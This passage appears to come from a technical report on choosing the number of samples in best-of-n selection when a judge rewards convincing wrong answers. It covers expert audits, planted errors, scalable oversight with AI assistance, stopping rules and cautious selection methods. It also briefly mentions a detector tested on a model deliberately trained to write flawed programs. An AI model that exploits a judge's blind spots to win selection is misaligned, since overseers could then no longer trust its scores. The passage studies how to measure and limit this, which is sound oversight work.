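Experts who are fooled by convincing errors don't meet this condition, because they go wrong on the same answers as the judge. In the running example, suppose the judge's error is 1 on convincing errors and 0 on everything else, so its variance is about 0.005. With one expert who misses half the convincing errors, the estimate of this variance is 0.0025. Adding a second such expert, who misses errors independently of the first, makes the estimate worse by lowering it to 0.00125, because only the convincing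 errors that both experts catch contribute to the covariance.

Counting rejections makes better use of the same two experts. Suppose both check 100 winners at n = 64, of which 27 are wrong. Each rejects about 14, with about 7 in common. The second expert caught half of the errors that the first one found, so its 14 rejections are probably about half of all the errors, which suggests a total of 28. Ecologists estimate animal populations in the same way, by marking some animals and counting how many they catch again. The estimate is too low if the same errors are hard for both experts, and it leaves out any error that would fool everyone.

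### A certificate that needs too many labels

Afrin and Shihab use two references to build a certificate, a guaranteed limit on how far the panel overstates the winner's quality. It works as follows:

1. Before seeing any results, put the panel's average score and both references on a scale from 0 to 1.
2. Draw two ordinary answers to each of N prompts.
3. For each reference, subtract its score from the panel's score on both answers, then take the difference between the two results. Call this Δ₁ for the first reference and Δ₂ for the second. Taking the difference cancels the panel's general leniency on that prompt.
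4. Average Δ₁Δ₂/2 over the prompts to estimate the variance of the panel's error.
5. Add a margin of 4√(log(1/δ)/(2N)) for sampling error, where δ is the accepted chance that the true variance is higher still. Call the total v.
6. Apart from general leniency, the overstatement at n is then at most √(2v log(n/δ)) + (2/3) log(n/δ), except with a further chance of δ.

The second term in step 6 allows for rare, large errors, whereas their earlier bound assumed that the error has light tails.

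Afrin and Shihab tested the certificate on GSM8K with 80 pairs of answers and δ = 0.025. One reference was the answer key and the other was a held-out reward model. Across 855 combinations of panel, scoring rule and n, the median estimate of the variance was 0.017, but the margin was 0.61. The resulting limit was always above 2, the largest error the scale allows, so the certificate was valid but uninformative. They calculate that shrinking the margin to the size of the estimate would take about 100,000 pairs.

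Even 100,000 pairs would not make the limit useful at these settings, because the second term doesn't depend on the number of pairs and is 4.8 at n = 32. Afrin and Shihab's sharper formula still gives 2.9, even if the variance is known to be exactly 0.017.

### Planted errors

A team can estimate how many errors its experts miss by mixing known wrong answers in with the winners. If the experts reject a share R of the real winners and miss a share m of the planted wrong answers, the corrected share of wrong winners is R/(1 − m). This assumes that the experts never reject a correct answer, which the team should check by planting some correct answers too.

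In the running example, 27.4% of the winners at n = 64 are wrong, and experts who miss half of these reject 13.7% of the winners. If they also miss half of the planted errors, the correction gives the correct 27.4%. But if there are only 40 planted errors and the experts miss 20, the miss rate m could be anywhere from 34% to 66%, and the corrected share anywhere from 21% to 41%.

Planted errors may also be easier to spot than errors in the selected samples. If the experts miss only 20% of the planted errors, the corrected share is 17%, which is still far too low. Wen and colleagues found a similar problem with an automatic detector that reads a model's internal activity. It worked well on a model deliberately trained to write flawed programs, but it did little better than guessing on the wrong programs that emerged from RLHF.

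Collecting planted errors by selection is therefore better than writing them by hand. The team can run best-of-n, with the same judge and the same n, on problems whose answers the team knows and the experts don't, and then plant the wrong answers that the judge selects.

False theorems are another source of flawed proofs. *Theorist Toolbox* (2026) reports that the strongest model tested on BrokenMath, a benchmark of altered theorems, still produced "proofs" of about 29% of the false statements. Each of these must contain an error that nobody had to insert. But experts may recognise that a statement is false without finding the flaw in its proof, which would make them seem more careful than they are. Both methods also require problems whose answers are already known, and experts may find those easier to check than the problems that made an audit necessary.

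### Stronger experts and AI assistance

Another way to measure missed errors is to have better experts check the same answers, as in sandwiching experiments. *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026) describes how non-experts in these experiments use the technique being tested to supervise a model on a task they could not oversee unaided. Experts who took no part then evaluate the result.

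In an audit, ordinary reviewers and stronger experts can judge the same winners. Suppose 27 of 100 winners are wrong. The experts reject 14 of these, the reviewers reject only 7 of those 14, and neither group notices the other 13. The reviewers miss 20 of the 27 errors, or about three-quarters, but they appear to miss only half when compared with the experts.

Comparing reviewers with experts is most useful at several values of n. If reviewers miss 20% of the errors that experts find at n = 8 and 50% at n = 64, selection is probably favouring errors that mislead people. The experts' own miss rate may be rising too, though the comparison can't measure that.

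Sometimes no single expert can judge the whole answer. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (2025) estimates accuracy from labels that only rule an answer out. A heart specialist, for example, can rule out a heart condition without knowing the right diagnosis. The estimate is unbiased when the labels are right, so it still depends on specialists not being fooled within their own fields.

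AI assistance can help reviewers find errors, but the form of assistance matters. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) tested it by having raters mark 1,918 sentences from answers by Google's Gemini as accurate or inaccurate. An AI rater was right 87.7% of the time, and the majority vote of several people 80.6%. On the 280 sentences where the AI was least confident, however, people were right 71.3% of the time and the AI 60.5%. Leaving those sentences to people raised overall accuracy to 89.3%, and also showing them the evidence the AI had found raised it to 91.3%.

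When the AI also showed its explanation, verdict and confidence, people relied on it too much. Showing only the evidence helped at first, but the benefit disappeared as people gained practice. Jain and colleagues also note that CriticGPT, a model that points out errors in other models' output, did better than individual people, but that people using it did no better than CriticGPT alone. A meta-analysis of 106 studies, cited in *READY or Not* (2026), found that people and AI together did worse on average than the better of the two alone.

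In best-of-n, dividing the work by confidence sends people the answers that the AI rater is unsure about, but convincing errors are answers that the judge scores highly. If the rater shares the judge's mistakes, people may never see these errors. An audit should therefore give reviewers a random sample of winners and use a critic that played no part in selection, though this won't reveal errors that fool both the critic and the reviewers. According to *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), there is no documented case of leading AI companies using methods of this kind, known as scalable oversight, in production.

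### Checking only what differs

A persuasive argument has less influence on an expert who checks single facts on which the candidate answers disagree instead of reading each answer in full. *Best-of-Evidence* (Zhang, Fang and colleagues, 2026) presents a selection method based on this idea and tests it on questions about medical images.

A model wrote 16 answers to each question. The system broke the answers into claims, such as the type of scan or the part of the body, and recorded which answers asserted or denied each one. It then chose the checks most likely to change the winner relative to the resources they required. One result could raise the scores of some candidates and lower those of others. In an ideal case with 64 candidates, one for every combination of six yes-or-no facts, six checks identify the right answer. Checking whole answers one at a time would take 60 checks for a 95%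 chance of finding it.

In practice, accuracy was just 0.26 to 0.58 points higher than with a majority vote across four datasets, and the difference was clearly above zero on only two. A language model did most of the checking, and its verdicts on individual claims were barely informative. On one dataset, the majority vote was wrong on 1,333 questions, but 706 of these had no correct answer among the candidates, so checking could not have helped.

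Experts might check individual claims more reliably than whole answers, and checking claims suits a nested audit. When the winners at n = 12 and n = 24 differ, experts can check only the claims that the two don't share. If both winners contain a false claim that makes them both wrong, missing it doesn't affect the comparison, though it does affect the accuracy estimate. Experts who check only claims can also miss a faulty step between true ones, and someone has to extract the claims without leaving out an important one.

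### Outcomes observed later

No argument can change whether a patch crashes a server or a forecast fails, so outcomes can expose errors that fooled the judge and every expert. They also directly measure what the user cares about, while planted errors and checked facts are only proxies for it.

But many errors take a long time to surface, and some never do. If a team counts every answer without a reported problem as correct, these hidden errors make the estimated turning point too large, just as errors that experts miss do. Waiting longer helps only if the remaining errors eventually cause a visible problem.

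A good answer can also have a bad outcome. A correct patch may fail because someone changed another part of the system, and sound forecasts of a 70% chance will look wrong 30% of the time. To compare values of n, a team has to assign them to prompts at random and follow up all the answers for the same length of time. Otherwise, answers released recently at a larger n could look better only because their errors have had less time to appear.

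## Choosing n when the evidence is incomplete

Scores, held-out judges, expert audits and later outcomes usually leave a team with a range of plausible values for n. The best choice within that range depends partly on how harmful a wrong answer would be.

### The cost of a wrong answer

Suppose a correct answer is worth 1 and a wrong answer is worth −c. If the system must always answer, its expected value is V(n) − c(1 − V(n)). This is largest where V(n) is largest, so c doesn't change the best n. It only affects whether the system is worth using, which requires an accuracy above c/(1 + c). At c = 4 the requirement is 80%, and the running example meets it from n = 5 to n = 44.

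The cost does change the best n if the system may return nothing. In the running example, suppose the judge recognises plain errors, and the system stays silent when every candidate is one. The expected value is then

0.995ⁿ − 0.695ⁿ − c(1 − 0.995ⁿ)

| Cost of an error, c | 0 | 1 | 4 | 10 | 30 | Over 60 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Best n | 12 | 10 | 7 | 5 | 2 | 0 |

At c = 0, silence is as bad as an error, and the best n is 12 as before. As c rises, the gain from replacing silence with a correct answer stays the same, but each convincing error does more harm. Above c = 60, even one sample is worse than none, because a 30% chance of gaining 1 doesn't make up for a 0.5% chance of losing c.

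Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, measured this effect on real programs. They drew 200 programs for each HumanEval problem from Llama 3.1 and Code Llama models. The system returned the first program that passed HumanEval's own tests within n attempts, and they used HumanEval+, a much larger set of tests, to check whether that program was correct. A correct program earned 1 point, a wrong one incurred a penalty that they varied from 0 to 8 points, and returning no program earned 0. With a penalty of 4, the best n was at most 5 for all four models, and with a high enough penalty it was 0.

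Those models are long out of date, so the figure of 5 is mainly of historical interest, but the reason for it still applies. As with the mathematics answers that experts re-checked, a program that passes only after several failures is more likely to be wrong, because the tasks left by then are mostly hard.

Stroebl and colleagues also give a simple model of this, with values measured for Llama 3.1 8B. The model solves 87% of attempts on easy tasks, which make up 58% of the total, and 13% on hard ones. The tests accept every correct program and a quarter of the wrong ones. These values give the following results:

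| Attempt | Remaining tasks that are hard | Passing programs that are wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 42% | 16% |
| 2 | 83% | 42% |
| 3 | 97% | 58% |

With c = 4, the first attempt is worth making but the second is not. With c = 1, the second is also worth making. A system can apply this without labels by giving up on a task after a few rejections.

The increase was steeper for some models than for others. For the Code Llama models, the share of wrong programs rose slowly with n, so the best n was much higher when errors did little harm. Stroebl and colleagues found no explanation for the difference.

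They also found that weaker models' passing programs were wrong more often. In the earlier comparison of Vicuna 7B and GPT-4o, the stronger model's wrong programs passed the tests more often, and *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* confirmed that trend across 17 models, with a rank correlation of 0.97. Both findings can hold because stronger models write far fewer wrong programs.

Whether reward models accepted more of a stronger model's wrong answers depended on the acceptance threshold. At a fixed threshold, 16 of 19 reward models accepted a larger share of wrong answers from a 70-billion-parameter Llama model than from an 8-billion-parameter one. When the threshold was reset for each Llama model so that 90% of its correct answers passed, only 9 of the 19 did. A team that changes models should therefore reset the threshold, which requires some labels.

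### Rules that save compute

Many methods for choosing n aim instead to get a high score from the judge with fewer samples. *ABoN* (Raman, Asi and Kale, 2025) divides a fixed number of samples among a batch of prompts. It draws a few answers to each prompt, uses their scores to estimate how much further sampling would raise the top score, and gives the remaining samples to the prompts with the largest expected gains. In tests on 12 pairs of language model and reward model, it was competitive with an equal division of 20% more samples.

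They illustrate the idea with two prompts. On the first, 95% of answers score 1, and on the second, 5% do. All other answers score 0. Dividing the samples equally gives each prompt 25. The adaptive method first draws 10 for each, almost always finds a high-scoring answer to the first prompt, and can then use the remaining 30 on the second. This raises the expected total score from 1.72 to 1.87. But if the high-scoring answers to the second prompt are wrong and have fooled the judge, the extra samples raise the chance of returning one from 72% to 87%.

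Other rules determine after each sample whether to continue. *Optimal Stopping vs Best-of-N for Inference Time Optimization* (2025) compares sampling to opening boxes that each take some effort to open and contain a reward, here the judge's score. If the distribution of scores is known, the best rule is to stop at the first score above a threshold, which is higher when each sample takes less compute. *Latency-Aware Adaptive Best-of-N* (2026) shows that, when scores are expressed as quantiles, such a rule can match the average score of best-of-n with about half the samples.

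In the running example, a stopping rule that matches the average score of best-of-64 sets its threshold at the 96.9th percentile. It is right 84% of the time, compared with 73% for best-of-64, because it takes the first answer above the threshold rather than the highest-scoring one. But if sampling takes so little compute that the threshold moves to the 99th percentile, accuracy falls to 50%. At the 99.5th percentile, every output is a convincing error, and this decline in accuracy can't be detected from the scores.

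Early stopping is safer with a judge that only accepts or rejects, because further samples don't make an accepted answer more reliable. In simulations on programming-contest problems, *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* stopped each task at its first accepted program and matched a fixed plan's success rate while using 5% to 25% less compute. Using the saved compute on unsolved tasks raised success by 0.56 points. However, accepted programs tend to be less reliable on those tasks, so the extra sampling could do harm where errors are serious.

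### Selection rules that make n matter less

Caution, Best-of-Tails and caps computed from labels all guard against the judge's errors. Three other rules also guard against them by limiting how strongly selection favours the top score, so n can grow without accuracy collapsing.

**Soft best-of-n** draws n answers and picks one at random, with probability proportional to e^(r/λ), where r is the judge's score. It approaches ordinary best-of-n as λ shrinks to 0, and a uniformly random choice as λ grows. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) proves that for a fixed λ, as n grows, the output distribution approaches one in which each answer's original probability is multiplied by e^(r/λ) and rescaled. The KL divergence between the two distributions shrinks in proportion to 1/n.

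This guarantee covers scores but not true quality. If scores are quantiles, a small λ gives the top of the ranking about the same weight as ordinary best-of-n with n = 1/λ. Setting λ to 0.1 is therefore roughly as risky as n = 10, however many samples the system draws. Khalaf and colleagues show that at the best λ, score and true quality are uncorrelated among the outputs, but checking this requires labels. They also propose Best-of-Poisson, which closely approximates the same distribution by running ordinary best-of-n with a random n. The average n then needs tuning instead of λ. In the running example, accuracy peaks at 92% with an average of 13.5 samples and falls at higher averages.

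**Inference-time pessimism** comes from Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*. It works as follows:

1. Draw n answers and score them.
2. Give each answer the weight max(0, (r − t)/β), choosing the cutoff t so that the weights average 1.
3. Go through a fresh batch of answers, or the same ones again, accepting each with probability proportional to its weight. Return the first one accepted.

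The weight rises in a straight line above the cutoff, so the very highest scores have only a modest advantage. Let ε² be the judge's average squared error on ordinary answers. Let C be 1 divided by the share of answers that are correct, if answers are simply right or wrong. Huang and colleagues prove that, once n is large enough, expected quality falls short of the best possible by at most a constant times

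√(Cε²) + βC + ε²/β

This limit doesn't grow with n. The corresponding limit for best-of-n contains √(nε²), and in some constructed cases the loss grows at about that rate.

The best β is about ε/√C, which depends on true quality. The experiments compared ordinary best-of-n at n = 8,192 with pessimism at its best β. With answers from Phi-3-Mini, pessimism had the higher average in 8 of 12 combinations of task and reward model, but many of the differences were not statistically significant. The clearest gain was on GSM8K with the weakest reward model, where best-of-n lowered accuracy by 5.6% relative to a single answer and pessimism raised it by 0.9%.

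The table shows accuracy in the running example with unlimited samples and scores expressed as quantiles.

| Rule | Too cautious | Near the best | Too greedy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Soft best-of-n | 41% (λ = 1) | 92% (λ = 0.07) | 61% (λ = 0.01) |
| Pessimism | 51% (β = 0.5) | 97% (β = 0.05) | 71% (β = 0.0005) |

A badly chosen setting is still costly, but even the greedy settings avoid the fall to zero that ordinary best-of-n suffers.

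**Best-of-majority** groups equivalent answers, discards any group that makes up less than a share α of the n samples, and selects the remaining group with the highest score. Di, Ji and colleagues (2025) prove that the loss stays limited as n grows if α is three-quarters of the probability that the model gives the best answer, but we can't know this probability without knowing which answer is best.

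In the running example, suppose all correct answers give the same number, all convincing errors give the same wrong number, and α is 2%. Accuracy is then 96% at n = 64 and over 99% at n = 256, compared with 73% and 28% for ordinary best-of-n. But if a common misreading produced the convincing error in 10% of answers, the filter would keep that error and the judge would still select it.

Di and colleagues tested the rule on competition mathematics (AIME24) with a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model and n between 100 and 2,000. Ordinary best-of-n tended to get worse as n grew. Best-of-majority stayed roughly level and did better than both best-of-n and majority voting at n = 200 and above. Di and colleagues set α by hand, at 1.5% for n = 100 and 0.5% for larger n. The rule requires answers that a program can match, so it suits numerical results better than essays or proofs.

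### A staged procedure

A team with access to experts can raise n in steps and require evidence for each one:

1. Start at n = 1. Set a limit on the number of prompts for each step, such as 200.
2. On new, randomly chosen prompts, run a nested audit of n against 2n, with experts grading both winners whenever they differ.
3. Keep a running total that starts at 1. Multiply it by 1.5 for each repair (wrong to right) and by 0.5 for each spoil (right to wrong).
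4. If the total reaches 20, double n, reset the total to 1 and return to step 2 with new prompts. If the prompts run out first, keep the current n.

The running total corrects for repeated looks at the data. If a team checks an ordinary two-sided test at the 5% level at five evenly spaced points and stops at the first significant result, it will get a false positive about 14% of the time. If doubling n doesn't help, repairs are no more likely than spoils, so the running total does not grow on average. The chance that it ever reaches 20 is then at most 1 in 20, however often the team looks.

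The 5% limit also covers the whole series of doublings. The procedure stops at the first doubling that fails, so it can only go too far if it first passes a doubling that doesn't help.

In the running example, a typical run goes like this:

| Step | Repairs | Spoils | Result | Accuracy at the larger n |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| n = 1 to 2 | 20.9% | 0.2% | Passes after about 40 prompts | 50.7% |
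| n = 2 to 4 | 24.5% | 0.5% | Passes after about 35 prompts | 74.7% |
| n = 4 to 8 | 17.4% | 1.5% | Passes after about 50 prompts | 90.6% |
| n = 8 to 16 | 4.9% | 3.6% | Usually fails after 200 prompts | 92.0% |

The team keeps n = 8, which is 2.3 points less accurate than the true peak at n = 12. Going from 8 to 16 would help slightly, but the gain is too small to detect with 200 prompts. That step passes by chance in about 7% of runs, and the step from 16 to 32 then almost always fails. The winner changes on half of the prompts and each change takes two verdicts, so the experts give about 325 verdicts in all.

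Requiring proof of a gain, rather than waiting for proof of harm, also gives some protection when experts are fooled. If the experts in this example approved every convincing error, they would never see a spoil, but the procedure would still stop at n = 8 or n = 16 because hardly any plain errors would be left to repair by then. The protection is weaker when many of the tasks are hard, because fooled experts could keep seeing apparent repairs at much larger n.

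The same method can account for the severity of errors. With c = 4 and silence allowed, going from silence to a correct answer scores +1, from silence to a wrong answer −4, and from correct to wrong −5. The team multiplies the total by 1 plus a tenth of this score. The step from n = 4 to n = 8 then takes roughly 750 prompts instead of 50, because the team has to rule out rare but serious errors.

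The procedure can stop too early if accuracy dips before it rises. An average can also hide groups of prompts that need different values of n. Running the procedure separately for easy and hard prompts helps with this, but it requires more verdicts.

Nobody has tested the whole combination on a real system, but some of its parts have been tested. Gui and colleagues used held-out prompts to test caps chosen from labelled answers, and *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* did the same for plans based on a labelled pilot. The limit on false positives has been proved mathematically for any judge, provided that the prompts are a random sample and the verdicts are right.

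### What to do with few labels, late labels or none

If experts can check answers but have little time, the number of verdicts they can give limits n. In the running example, about 40 verdicts are enough to justify n = 2, 75 for n = 4 and 125 for n = 8. A team that can't get enough verdicts for the next larger n should keep its current n.

If labels arrive only after deployment, the team can run the same comparison on live prompts. When the winners at n and 2n differ, the team sends one of them at random and records the outcome after a fixed waiting period. This reveals only one outcome from each pair, so it takes more prompts than the expert audit. In the running example, showing that n = 8 beats n = 4 would take about 100 prompts, roughly twice as many as the audit.

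If labels will never be available, no evidence can justify a large n, but a small n limits the possible loss. In the four earlier cases with identical scores, 30% of answers are correct and convincing errors make up 0%, 0.05%, 0.5% or 5%. With n = 8, accuracy is within 6 points of the best possible in every case, while n = 256 can lose more than 60 points. A softer selection rule with a cautious setting can limit the loss further.

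Keeping n small doesn't help when the model is hardly ever right. If one answer in a thousand is correct, best-of-8 will almost always fail, and a much larger n would rely on a judge whose highest scores nobody has checked. The system should then decline to answer or pass the question to a person, unless a wrong answer would do very little harm. Declining also makes sense on individual prompts when the judge has rejected several candidates in a row, or when a held-out judge rejects the winner. Neither signal proves that an answer is wrong, and on tasks where errors do no harm, acting on them can make results worse. In one test on SWE-bench Verified, *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* rejected single attempts that a language-model judge scored below 0.5, and the share of issues solved fell from 32.5% to 25.1%.
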